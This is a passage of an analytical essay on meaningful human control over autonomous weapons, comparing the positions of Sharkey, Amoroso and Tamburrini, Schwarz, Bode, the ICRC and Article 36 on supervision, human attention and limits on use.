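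Sharkey's legal point does not depend on experiments in the same way. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. A supervisor could follow this rule at level 4 by vetoing every doubtful attack. But if she is still in doubt when the time runs out, the weapon attacks, which is the opposite of what the rule requires. This is a serious objection to a weapon that targets people, but it has little force against a gun that fires at missiles, unless the "missile" might be an aircraft with people in it.

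Sharkey demands that a person have time to deliberate, so he rules out any system that doesn't allow it. A ship under missile attack would therefore have to switch off its gun, because nobody can deliberate in the few seconds available.

### Rules that vary with the weapon

Two other ICRAC members, the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini, tried to avoid that result in 2019. Their paper *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* keeps Sharkey's five levels but argues that no single level suits every weapon. *Filling the Empty Box*, a shorter version of the argument, describes meaningful human control as so far "little more than an empty box".

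They want human control to stop a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians, keep someone legally accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions about people's lives. They think a Dutch proposal, under which commanders exercise control while planning the attack, is too permissive, because a weapon that searches for targets may encounter things nobody planned for. They also think a strict rule for all weapons would be too restrictive, since it could outlaw missile defences whose lawfulness nobody has disputed.

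Their alternative is a set of "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes what the weapon does (whether it attacks or defends, and whether its targets are people or objects), where it operates (above all, whether civilians are nearby) and how (whether it loiters, learns or works in a swarm, all of which make it harder to predict). The "then" part sets which of the five levels the law requires. Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and a state may use a level with less human control only under an exception that other states have agreed to. A government that wants less control over a new kind of weapon therefore has to argue for an exception, and the default applies until other states agree.

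| Level | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. A person selects the target and starts the attack | Ideal | Default |
| 2. A program lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person deliberates | Default |
| 3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable | Possible exception for targets planned in advance, or for places without civilians |
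| 4. A program attacks unless a person stops it | Unacceptable | Possible exception for purely defensive weapons |
| 5. A program attacks with no further human involvement | Unacceptable | Incompatible with control, unless the limits on area and time are extremely tight |

They accept level 3 for planned targets because someone has already deliberated, and the operator only has to check for relevant changes, such as a school bus parking beside the target. But Sharkey's point about missing evidence still applies, because this check mostly involves looking for things the display may not show, and people who reason quickly are bad at that.

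The exception at level 5 is narrow. If a person fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as level 1, because a person chose the tanks. They do not count the British Brimstone missile as level 1 when it searches a designated box for targets, because the missile then selects the targets.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also set conditions on design and training. Operators should be able to understand the information the weapon uses and get an explanation of what it is about to do. In 2019 most deep neural networks could not provide such an explanation, and Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that weapons that fail these conditions are incompatible with meaningful control. Read strictly, this rules out many AI-based weapons even when a person chooses the target from a list.

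### A gun at sea and a drone over a town

The ship's gun from the earlier examples follows fixed rules to defend a crewed vessel against missiles in open water. A rule covering it might require only a supervisor who can override the weapon, provided that the weapon does not loiter or learn and is used only to defend an inhabited site or vehicle against incoming missiles. Amoroso and Tamburrini name Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS as weapons that could qualify.

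A drone that circles over a town for hours, looking for enemy radars to dive into, falls under none of the exceptions because it loiters and attacks targets of opportunity among civilians. The default rule therefore applies, and a person must choose each target. If the enemy parked a mobile radar next to a hospital, a supervisor with only a veto would have to notice the hospital and stop the drone, perhaps after several uneventful hours. Under the default rule, the drone would keep circling until she picked the radar, so a lapse in her attention would leave the radar intact and the patients unharmed.

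The rules lead to sensible results in both cases, but their justification for the gun is odd. Sharkey's level 4 is a veto within a restricted time. Amoroso and Tamburrini dropped the time limit from their wording and then applied the level to missile defence, where time is shortest. In a footnote they concede that some defensive reactions may be too fast for people to follow and might need their own rules. If so, the veto does little to make the gun acceptable. It is acceptable mainly because of its targets, location and simplicity, which commanders and engineers settle before anyone starts watching it, and this is close to the Dutch view that Amoroso and Tamburrini reject.

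The veto may still be of some use. A supervisor who learns that a friendly helicopter is ten minutes away can hold the gun's fire before the helicopter arrives. But this is an ordinary decision about when the weapon should be on, and she can make it without reacting faster than a machine.

An exception for "defensive" weapons could also cover systems that shoot at aircraft, because a military would call most air defence systems defensive. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, bases her analysis of air defence on five disasters, including the destruction of three airliners in 1988, 2014 and 2020. Amoroso and Tamburrini have shells and missiles in mind, so a treaty would have to limit the exception to those targets.

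Their proposal supports requiring a form of control and prohibiting whatever falls short of it. It handles unreliable supervision better than Sharkey's does, because it does not use the veto during long, uneventful watches, when people supervise worst. It might not survive negotiation, though, since under a consensus rule any one state could block an exception that another wants.

### Schwarz: losing the ability to judge

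Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London who is now ICRAC's vice-chair, doubts that even the default levels are safe. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, she builds on Sharkey's account of automatic reasoning, but she is mainly concerned with AI systems that keep a person in the process, such as ATLAS, a US Army project for ground vehicles. ATLAS gives its operator a list of objects of interest to choose from, which makes it a level 2 system. It is meant to let crews acquire, identify and engage targets three times as fast as they can by hand.

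Schwarz takes her conditions for moral agency from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. A person must see herself as a moral agent, know enough to foresee what may happen, and reach the decision by her own reasoning, without undue influence. Schwarz thinks an AI weapon interferes especially with the second and third conditions.

An operator may lack the knowledge needed for deliberate judgment, because a neural network may rely on features that no operator would guess. One network, for example, told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. An operator could gradually learn a system's quirks, but frequent software updates may change the system before she does. Schwarz contrasts this with a subordinate who may know a human commander's background and prejudices well enough to challenge a bad order. The operator's own reasoning is also constrained, because she sees the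 situation only through the interface, and people tend to treat such a system as the expert and themselves as novices.

Schwarz warns that the result may be a "de-skilling of moral faculties", in which people who keep deferring to machines about killing become worse at making such decisions. Unlike automation bias, which leads an operator to make a mistake on a particular occasion, de-skilling builds up over years, and a shorter watch or a better alarm would not help.

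The de-skilling claim is also the least tested in this debate. The studies of automation bias that she cites measure single decisions. She also cites research in which military personnel attributed a mind and agency to autonomous weapons, but this shows how people perceive the weapons, not that their own judgment declined. A proper test would follow crews over several years and compare their moral judgments with those of similar crews who choose targets unaided. Without such a study, de-skilling is only a reasonable worry, based on an analogy with pilots whose manual flying skills decline.

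Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, goes further on the point about time, calling AI's emphasis on speed "utterly incompatible with ethical deliberation". This seems too strong as a claim about the technology. If a machine finds a target in a third of the time, the crew could spend the other two thirds thinking. But armies mostly want the machine so that they can fire sooner, and it is this use of the saved time that conflicts with deliberation. A rule could require a minimum delay before non-urgent attacks.

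The 2025 essay also criticises philosophers who reduce the ethics of war to formulas in which a given condition yields a given answer. This criticism applies much less to Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules, which look a little like such formulas but determine who must make the judgment and leave the judgment itself to that person.

Schwarz does not quite conclude that AI-supported weapons should be banned, though a ban seems to follow if control is a condition of their use and no one can exercise morally adequate control over them. In the earlier article she doubts that control can be morally meaningful but still finds the standard useful in law for securing a minimum of human involvement. In 2025 she asks for "maximally restrictive ideas about the use of violence" without proposing a specific prohibition. Her argument mostly supports doubt about the standard, because a weapon could meet every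 formal test of human control while its operator had stopped exercising moral judgment.

### Bode: when weak control becomes normal

Ingvild Bode's doubt rests on history. She argues that states broadly agree that people must control the use of force but have never settled how much control is enough, and that in the meantime they have in effect set the level through the weapons they build and use. Since the 1960s, designers of air defence systems have automated more and more tasks because missiles left people too little time. The French Crotale's software automates detection and tracking, and the operator has a limited time to override its choice of sensor. Operators of such systems may have only a couple of seconds to decide.

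Bode and Tom Watts had already described how operators became passive supervisors. In her lecture *Which practices shape norms*, Bode adds a claim about norms, by which she means shared ideas of what is appropriate, written or unwritten. She argues that designing these weapons, training people for them and using them made a diminished form of control seem "normal". Diplomats then mostly ignored the existing weapons, or occasionally approved of them, and so endorsed the lower standard without examining it. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, Bode and Huelss (2022) see a similar process with armed drones, which appear to have made targeted killing acceptable to some states without any change in the law.

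This is a problem for Amoroso and Tamburrini, who defend their exception for missile defences partly on the ground that nobody has disputed the lawfulness of these systems. If Bode is right, people would be unlikely to protest after decades of habituation, so the lack of protest is weak evidence that the control is adequate. A better argument for the exception is that a weapon that fires only at shells and missiles rarely endangers anyone's life by mistake. That argument holds whether or not people have grown used to the weapon, but it does not cover systems that also shoot at aircraft.

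Bode's evidence that the role of operators has shrunk is good, since it rests on a catalogue of actual systems and on documented accidents. Her evidence that this lowered the general standard is more indirect, because she has to infer what states consider appropriate from what they build and what they leave unsaid. States may accept weak control in missile defence because missile defence is urgent, and expect more control elsewhere. The history of the Brimstone missile suggests this. Amoroso and Tamburrini recount that its original autonomous mode was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that would increase human control by letting a person select the target with a laser.

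Loitering munitions, drones that circle and then dive into a target, are a harder test of Sharkey's levels. Most manufacturers describe them as having a human in or on the loop, but Bode notes that many also hint that the weapons could attack without one. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Turkish Kargu-2 autonomously in 2020. The manufacturer replied that an operator carries out every mission, although it had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". An outsider cannot tell from the weapon which account is true. This matters for any treaty based on levels of control, because the same drone may operate at level 3 one day and level 5 the next. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention a proposal that states keep a record of each engagement and hand it over when there is good reason to suspect illegal autonomous use. Such records could also show how often supervisors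 intervene.

Bode's argument casts doubt on human control as militaries now practise it, but she wants to raise the standard rather than drop it. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (2025), an article from a project at her research centre, identifies twelve concerns that arise at stages from before a system's development to the review after its use. In January 2026 the project published a toolkit of best practices for policymakers, developers and users. Its aim, according to the University of Southern Denmark's *Governing AI technologies in weapon systems from the bottom up*, is to spread a positive norm of human control from below.

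The toolkit relies on the same process that Bode blames for the decline, in which whatever militaries do often enough comes to seem normal. A few armed forces could therefore raise expectations without a treaty by giving operators more time and better information. But operators lost their active role in air defence because missiles were too fast for them, and best practices cannot change that. Voluntary improvement is more promising for weapons like the drone over the town, where an army can usually wait for a person to decide.

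## The Red Cross position: from supervision to limits on use

In 2019 the ICRC called human supervision of an autonomous weapon, with the power to intervene and switch it off, an "absolute minimum" requirement. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from October 2025, asks for this only "to the maximum extent feasible". Most of its demands concern what a weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times. The ICRC had already listed limits of this kind alongside supervision in 2019, so its position has changed mainly in emphasis.

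### Three conditions for a supervisor

The ICRC based its 2019 report on a meeting with experts in autonomy, AI and robotics, and gave diplomats at the CCW a three-page summary as a working paper. According to the ICRC, a person on the loop can supervise effectively only if she has continuous situational awareness, enough time to override the weapon or switch it off, and a way to do so, which might be physical controls or, for a distant weapon, a permanent communication link.

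Engineers can check the time available to respond and the communication link before anyone uses the weapon. If a gun fires four seconds after it detects a target, and people need six seconds to respond, the weapon fails the test however alert its supervisor is. Awareness is harder to check in advance because it has to be "continuous" for as long as the weapon is on, and people lose awareness on long, uneventful watches.

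The ICRC says that even a supervisor who meets all three conditions is "not a panacea", because of automation bias, a lack of situational awareness, and the moral buffer. The second reason is odd, since a supervisor who lacks situational awareness has not met the first condition. The ICRC probably means that a supervisor may not take in everything she needs to know even when a display shows it to her.

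The moral buffer is the operator's tendency to treat the machine as a legitimate authority and leave responsibility to it. The ICRC takes the idea from Mary Cummings, whose Tomahawk experiment Sharkey cited in arguing against weapons that need only a person's approval. It is easy to confuse with automation bias, which would lead a supervisor to believe the gun's classification of a helicopter as a missile. With a moral buffer, she may doubt the classification and still let the gun fire because she sees the decision as the gun's. Shorter watches would not help her, and better information might not either.

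The evidence for the moral buffer is thin. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) quotes Cummings's warning to designers that highly automated decision aids "can possibly allow users to perceive the computer as a legitimate authority". The quoted passage includes no estimate of how often this happens.

### How much of the evidence is about attention

The ICRC's 2019 working paper mentions neither vigilance nor attention. The full report mentions people's "limited attention span" when it explains shared control, in which a person controls the targeting and a machine does other work, such as flying the aircraft. The ICRC treats limited attention there as a reason to give some of the person's work to a machine, not as a reason to doubt that a person can supervise a machine for hours.

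The ICRC cites three sources on the problems of supervision: Cummings's 2006 article on interface design, a 2017 study of the Patriot system by John Hawley of the US Army Research Laboratory, and a magazine article about the crash of Air France Flight 447. None of them is an experiment on sustained attention.

Boulanin and colleagues address human attention much more directly. Their study was a joint project of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and two of the four authors worked for the ICRC, but it does not state the official view of either organisation. Boulanin and colleagues call people "by default bad supervisors" of autonomous systems because human attention is "neither constant nor consistent", and add that a person's attention span decreases over time, which describes the vigilance decrement without using the term. They also repeat a commander's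 question that Hawley heard about after Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. The commander wanted to know how to establish vigilance at the right moment in a job that was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

In support, Boulanin and colleagues cite Hawley, the psychologist James Reason, and the flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, but not Mackworth's clock test. The flight simulation supports them less well than they suggest. They write that people monitor a machine less closely the more reliable they think it is, but in the smaller 1992 version of the simulation, participants with the more reliable machine did no worse. The simulation better supports their warning that the risk is high for operators who have several tasks at once, since the participants who overlooked failures were busy with other work.

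They also describe the opposite problem, under-trust, in which an operator ignores a machine that is right. Their example is the *Vincennes*, so they agree with Kahn and colleagues rather than Puscas about what went wrong on that ship. They attribute the Patriot accidents to an "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which an operator who has had little to do cannot work out what is happening in time to act.

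The ICRC's own later documents largely omit this evidence. The references that the ICRC (2021) published with its formal position include the 2019 report and the SIPRI study, but no experiment on attention. The 2025 position paper does not mention vigilance or automation bias. Anyone citing the ICRC for the claim that people cannot stay alert therefore has to rely mainly on a study that does not represent the ICRC's views.

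### Control that does not need a watcher

Boulanin and colleagues divide human control over an autonomous weapon into three kinds. Control over the weapon's parameters means limiting its targets, its area and hours of operation, and the force it can deliver. It also includes a fail-safe that shuts the weapon down if it goes outside those limits. Control over the environment means keeping civilians and friendly forces away, for example with an exclusion zone at sea or fences and warnings on land. Control through human–machine interaction covers supervising the weapon, intervening in its operation and training people to do both.

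Suppose the supervisor of the ship's gun has dozed off and a friendly helicopter approaches. She cannot veto an attack while asleep, but the other safeguards do not depend on her being awake. The gun will not fire if engineers have set it to fire only at objects that fly faster than any helicopter, or if a timer has already switched it off. And the helicopter would not be there if the navy had kept all friendly aircraft out of the area.

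| Kind of control | Examples | If the supervisor is not watching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapon's parameters | Target type, area, duration, automatic shutdown | Still works, provided the limits suit the place |
| Environment | Exclusion zone, fence, warnings | Still works, provided somebody enforces it |
| Human–machine interaction | Display, veto, off switch | Fails, unless somebody else alerts her |

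The first two kinds have their own weaknesses. A sensor measures heat, speed or shape, and a civilian vehicle may match a military one on all three. Exclusion zones also depend on people, although these may be radio operators or patrol crews, whose work involves more than watching a screen. Armies have tried to protect civilians from landmines with fences and warning signs. Boulanin and colleagues point out that these measures did not work well enough, and that states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

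They conclude that militaries need to combine the three kinds of control, in proportions that depend on the weapon, the place and the user. For example, when a ship is defending itself against many missiles at once, its crew cannot supervise each shot, so the navy should compensate with stricter limits on the gun and its surroundings. If those limits are good enough, the safety of the attack no longer depends much on the crew's supervision, which is the weakest safeguard.

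Boulanin and colleagues also allow supervision to compensate for an unpredictable environment. Where civilians are concentrated and conditions change quickly, a commander cannot rely on what she knew when she planned the attack, so they want real-time supervision along with limits on time and area. This reliance on supervision is harder to defend, because it gives the supervisor the most to do where her mistakes are most likely to kill civilians.

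One remedy they suggest is more supervisors, each with a separate job. They borrow a formula from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

N_h = N_v + N_p + 1

Here N_h is the number of people needed, N_v is the number of vehicles, and N_p is the number of payloads they carry. The extra person is a safety officer. By this rule, one drone with one payload needs three people, and twenty such drones need 41. An army that bought the drones to save personnel is unlikely to staff them this way.

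### The recommendations of 2021 and 2025

In its formal position, published on 12 May 2021, the ICRC asked states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, to ban those that target people (for legal and ethical reasons that have little to do with attention), and to regulate the rest. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, the limits on the rest should cover the types of target and the duration, area, scale and situations of use. Supervision comes last in the list, as part of a requirement for human–machine interaction.

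The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, but it also holds that every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to some degree. In its 2019 report, the ICRC distinguishes reliability from predictability, using a landmine as an example. A mine may be reliable, in that it goes off every time something heavy enough presses on it, and everyone knows how it works. But its consequences are unpredictable because whoever lays it does not know who will step on it, or when.

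The ban would apply to weapons whose workings and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain with a reasonable degree of certainty. The ICRC's main examples are weapons that keep learning after activation and some kinds of swarm. It compares their use to "blind firing". States would probably spend years disputing what counts as "reasonable". But the ban would help supervisors as well as commanders, because someone who cannot tell what a weapon ought to do next will struggle to notice when it does something wrong.

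For all other autonomous weapons, the 2025 paper asks for these limits:

- Targets must be military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.
- Armies must restrict how long the weapon operates, over what area, and how many attacks it can make.
- They may use it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- A person must be able to supervise it effectively, intervene in time and switch it off, as far as this is feasible. If it is not, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

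The phrase "by nature" excludes objects that are lawful targets only at certain times. A truck that carries soldiers to the front in the morning may carry refugees in the afternoon and look the same on both trips. The ICRC contrasts a weapon that targets repurposed utility trucks with one that is triggered by the sound and shape of a type of enemy submarine and is much less likely to attack a merchant ship. The commander's judgment about the submarine should still be correct when the weapon strikes, whereas somebody would have to keep checking how the truck was being used.

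The ICRC bases its legal argument for these limits on the fact that a person who activates the weapon does not know what it will strike, where or when. The ICRC holds that an attack starts at activation, so she must judge at that point whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful. On this view, even a perfect supervisor who checked each strike beforehand and stopped the unlawful ones would not solve the problem, because cancelling an attack later does not supply the judgment that was missing when it started.

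The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack starts, and some argue that it starts only when the weapon detects or selects a target. On that view, a supervisor could make the legal judgment while the weapon was running, and her attention would matter far more. The evidence about human attention, which the 2025 paper leaves out, is therefore useful to the ICRC because it gives states that reject the ICRC's definition a separate reason to want the same limits.

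### Twenty minutes or twelve hours

Suppose a drone circles over open country and dives into enemy radars, and civilian vehicles enter each square kilometre at random, once every ten hours on average. If the drone's commander lets it search one square kilometre for 20 minutes, the chance that at least one vehicle enters during the search is about 3%. If the search lasts 12 hours, the chance is about 70%. If the drone patrols 100 square kilometres for 12 hours, the commander should expect about 120 arrivals.

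Most of these vehicles will never be in danger, because they will not be near a radar when the drone dives, but the supervisor has to find out which ones will be.

On the 20-minute mission, somebody studies the square just before launch, and the supervisor then watches for changes. The whole area may fit on one screen, and a new vehicle will probably stand out. On the 12-hour patrol, the picture from launch soon goes out of date, and the supervisor has to keep building a new one for ground she may not have seen before. The crew will need several shifts and may lose information at each handover. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that a weapon may need less supervision while it travels than while it is armed and searching, but the drone on this patrol searches the whole time, so she can't supervise it any less closely.

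The short mission only partly protects her attention, since much of the vigilance decrement comes early in a watch. If she misses 30% of arrivals on the short mission and 45% on the long patrol, she misses an average of 0.01 vehicles on the mission and 54 on the patrol. Her weaker attention on the patrol multiplies the misses by 1.5, while the larger area and longer time multiply them by 3,600.

This comparison makes the short mission look better than it should, because the short mission covers much less ground. An army could search all 100 square kilometres for 12 hours by flying 3,600 short missions, but it should also expect 120 arrivals during them. The time limit would then help only because somebody looks at each square before each launch and can hold the drone back if a vehicle is already there. After a few hundred launches, this check could easily become a formality. The ICRC wants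 to limit the scale of use, including the number of attacks a weapon can make. If the limit also covered how often an army may reactivate the weapon, it would mostly prevent armies from using repeated short missions to get around the time limit.

### Why keep the supervisor at all?

The ICRC still wants a human supervisor, even if people supervise badly, mainly for legal reasons. The law obliges attackers to call off or halt an attack, so far as they can, once they learn that the target is not military or that civilians would suffer excessive harm. The ICRC therefore argues that weapons should let users monitor the situation and intervene. If an army can choose between an autonomous weapon that its crew can stop and one that they cannot, the law may sometimes require the first, or even a weapon that is not autonomous.

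This argument supports requiring a way to stop the attack more strongly than it supports requiring a person to watch it. Suppose an aid agency radios that a convoy has taken a wrong turn towards the drone's search area. That makes it apparent that the attack may have to stop, even if the supervisor was not paying attention when the call came. She needs a working link and someone to tell her, but she doesn't need to stay alert for hours. The 12-hour patrol, however, is far more likely to produce an emergency that she has to discover for herself.

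A supervisor is also useful as a backup, because she can catch some of the commander's forecasting errors. If something unforeseen happens on 3% of short missions and she misses 30% of these events, about 1% of missions have an uncaught problem. At that rate she is a reasonable second safeguard, though she would be a poor sole one. The benefit disappears if the army uses her presence to justify a longer patrol or a busier area, as Boulanin and colleagues' second kind of compensation could encourage it to do. The ICRC's 2025 proposals guard against this better, because they keep autonomous weapons away from civilians whether or not anyone is supervising.

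"To the maximum extent feasible" is a weaker standard than the ICRC set in 2019, and a government could interpret it loosely. It could claim, for example, that supervision is not feasible for a drone it chose to send beyond radio range. The fallback is a mechanism that destroys or neutralises the weapon. As a precedent, states agreed in 1907 that certain sea mines must become harmless once the user lost control of them.

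Such a mechanism needs nobody's attention, but it does not fully replace a supervisor. A drone set to neutralise itself after an hour can still attack the wrong target in the first ten minutes. A weapon that nobody can call back would seem to need tighter limits on time and area, and Boulanin and colleagues recommend such limits when supervision is weak. The 2025 paper asks for strict limits on every autonomous weapon, but it does not say that those without a supervisor need stricter ones.

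### What the limits would cost an army

A commander could object that these limits remove much of the reason for having an autonomous weapon. A drone that can wait for 12 hours is useful against radars because their crews cannot keep them switched off all day. If the enemy learns that the drone searches for only 20 minutes, the crews can turn the radars off for that long. The ban on use near civilians would protect any radar in a town, which would give the enemy a reason to put radars there. A limit on the number of attacks would reduce the value of a swarm, which is meant to strike many targets at once.

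In 2021 the ICRC stated that its proposals were in line with current military practice. There is good evidence for this. A SIPRI survey that the ICRC cited in 2019 had found 49 existing weapon systems that met its definition of an autonomous weapon. Such weapons generally attacked objects such as missiles and radars, and most operated for limited periods from a fixed position. The limits would therefore barely restrict the navy when it uses the ship's gun against missiles in open water.

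But the reply covers only what armies were already doing. By 2025 the ICRC was reporting military interest in swarms, a wider range of targets, and offensive weapons such as loitering munitions. Armies that want these weapons would give up a lot under the proposed rules. The ICRC would probably agree, since it wants states to act before the weapons are in wide use. It points to the ban on blinding lasers, which states agreed to before any army had used them on the battlefield, and contrasts it with landmines, which military powers have been reluctant to give up before their rivals do.

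The ICRC could better reply that its limits apply only while the weapon chooses its own targets. The drone could still patrol for 12 hours and find a radar, as long as a person approved the attack. With a human in the loop, it would fall outside the limits, and a lapse in that person's attention would only delay the attack. For weapons that do not need to react in seconds, the army keeps most of the patrol's value and loses only the ability to attack without approval.

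This reply does not work if the enemy jams the radio link. A drone that has to ask permission then cannot attack, while an autonomous one can, and this is when an army would most want autonomy. But with the link jammed, no supervisor can stop the autonomous drone. Under the ICRC's rules it could still attack, but only for a short time, over a small area without civilians, and against an object that is certain to be military. How much an army would lose by following these rules depends on how often it fights without a working link and how often the radars it wants to destroy are near civilians.

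## Article 36, meaningful human control and the case for prohibition

The ICRC derived its limits on use from what a commander can know when she switches a weapon on. Article 36, a British non-profit that helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, has reached similar limits through the idea of meaningful human control, which campaigners use to argue for prohibition. Supervision is a small part of what Article 36 means by control, and most of its case for a ban has nothing to do with attention.

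### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A month later, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared this promise with the Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine. The doctrine described a drone that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who may authorise an attack. It called letting the drone fire on the basis of its own sensors "only a small technical step". The ministry expected testing to be slow and extremely expensive, but thought such an attack would be entirely legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly.

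The minister's promise might not rule out that drone, because someone always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission. Article 36 therefore asked for "meaningful" control over individual attacks, with three requirements. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a target was suggested and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people responsible must be accountable for the outcome. These requirements don't oblige anyone to watch the weapon after the attack has started.

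Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (November 2013) warned that having a person "in", "on" or "touching" the loop does not guarantee meaningful control. Its example was an operator who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. Even if she is fully alert, she doesn't know what she is shooting at.

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, it became a major theme of the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, where Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks. The phrase's vagueness probably helped it spread, because governments could support it before agreeing on how much control was enough.

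### The four elements

Article 36 (2016) made the idea more specific in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a paper by its managing partner, Richard Moyes. He lists four elements, most of which people settle before launch: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgment and action, with the possibility of timely intervention; and accountability.

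| Element | Before launch | After launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictable, reliable and transparent technology | Engineers design and test the weapon, and users learn how it works | Needs no supervisor unless the weapon malfunctions |
| Accurate information | The commander learns what the weapon will treat as a target and what is in the area | Somebody has to notice if this information goes out of date |
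| Timely judgment and intervention | A person decides to activate the weapon | A supervisor may have to stop it |
| Accountability | The armed forces establish who answers for the attack and the equipment | Investigators need records |

An attentive supervisor matters mainly because conditions can change after launch. Moyes would mostly address this by limiting the area and duration of an operation, so that less can change. He argues that in equally complex environments, a larger area or a longer operation always means less control, although a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small area on land. He adds that a weapon that operates for longer may also need some capacity for intervention. The supervisor would therefore be needed mainly on long watches, when people supervise worst.

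Some existing weapons allow no supervision after launch. When an army fires a sensor-fused weapon such as the SMArt 155 over a chosen area, its sensors search for something like the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first object that matches. Article 36 (2014) points out that a tractor or a school bus might also match, and that neither manufacturers nor governments had published what testing they had done on this. An alert supervisor could not prevent a strike on the bus, because the commander cannot control what the weapon hits after firing it. Describing the target more narrowly or choosing an area without buses could prevent it.

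Moyes insists on control over individual attacks because the law requires people to make judgments about each attack. He accepts that one attack may strike several vehicles, but he worries that autonomy will encourage armies to define "attack" too broadly. An army might count a drone's destruction of thirty vehicles across a province in a day as a single attack and have a commander approve it only once. He holds that a machine must not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgment, but he concedes that the law alone does not settle where one attack ends.

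What counts as a single attack largely determines how much depends on the supervisor's attention. If each vehicle counts as a separate attack, the drone has to wait for a person to approve each strike, and an inattentive person delays it. If the whole day counts as one attack, the drone relies until evening on the judgment the commander made that morning, and only an alert supervisor can correct it.

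### Testing a weapon for control

The organisation shares its name with article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether new weapons would be lawful. In a second paper from April 2016, Article 36 argued that these national reviews were a weak safeguard on their own. Fewer than thirty states were known to carry them out. States do not have to publish the results, no international body oversees the reviews, and there was little evidence that the reviews had ever kept a problematic weapon out of service.

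Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a discussion paper for the CCW, proposes combining the reviews with a treaty that requires human control. It suggests questions for the reviewers:

- What might match the weapon's description of a target, besides the intended objects?
- Can the user restrict the area and time enough for a commander to foresee the consequences of an attack?
- Can the weapon report enough for her to judge whether it should continue?
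- Can she deactivate it or change its settings after launch?

The answers affect one another. For example, a weapon with broadly defined targets may need to be limited to a smaller area and a shorter time. Reviewers would also have to review a weapon again after a software update, since the update can change how people control it.

Reviewers would catch many bad weapons with these questions, but the ones about intervention only establish whether an alert commander could intervene. A drone that sends clear video and obeys a stop command within two seconds would do well on them even if its supervisor had to watch for twelve hours. Article 36 does not suggest asking how long a supervisor can watch effectively, how many drones each supervisor has to watch, or what share of wrongful attacks crews stop in trials. It does call for performance data from realistic conditions, so without changing the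 scheme, reviewers could put crews through full-length watches with one or two planted errors and record how many they catch.

In its submission to the UN Secretary-General, Article 36 (2024) set out its proposals as a few short rules. Users must sufficiently understand the weapon, including what triggers it, and sufficiently evaluate the place where they will use it. They must also limit the duration and area of its use enough to apply the law meaningfully. States would prohibit systems that users cannot operate in this way, and separately prohibit the use of autonomous weapons to target people directly. The list of duties is not meant to be complete, but it no longer mentions intervention.

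Article 36 says that existing missile defences should stay lawful because users can understand what triggers them, can control where and for how long they operate, and are not using them to target people. This reasoning gives no role to a supervisor with a veto, so the ship's gun from the earlier examples could meet these conditions even if its supervisor had fallen asleep, though a navy would still have good reason to want the supervisor awake.

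Article 36 rejects the second premise of the argument from human attention, that control means real-time supervision. Its alternative depends heavily on the word "sufficiently", which Article 36 does not define. The group wants states to agree on general rules before judging particular technologies, such as a machine-learning system that recognises enemy tanks. That is a reasonable way to write a treaty, but without a definition a government could still call a twelve-hour search sufficiently limited.

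### Three different bans

People who want to "ban killer robots" may mean any of three bans. The first would cover every weapon that selects and attacks targets after activation, including the ship's gun and the SMArt 155. The second would cover only weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. The third would cover weapons that target people. Article 36, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots now ask for the second and third, along with rules for all other autonomous weapons.

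The campaigners' older vocabulary makes a ban on all autonomous weapons look more popular than it is. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) defines "fully autonomous weapons" as those that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. A ban based on this definition would not cover a missile defence gun that people do control.

Some of the campaigners' arguments could support a total ban. Human Rights Watch objects to leaving life-and-death decisions to machines that cannot comprehend the value of human life. Article 36 argued in 2013 that weighing civilian harm against military advantage requires a moral judgment that software cannot make. These are good reasons not to let a machine make that judgment, however accurate it becomes. But a commander who switches on a gun to shoot down missiles over an empty sea has already made the judgment herself. Evidence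 about the limits of attention would justify banning her gun only if human control always required a person to watch the weapon as it operates.

Human Rights Watch wants to ban weapons that "by their nature" operate without meaningful human control, such as those whose machine-learning algorithms produce unpredictable or inexplicable effects. It points to the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines, which bans mines set off by their victims but not those a soldier detonates by remote control. It also cites a 1969 UN report, which warned that wind could carry chemical and biological agents out of their users' control.

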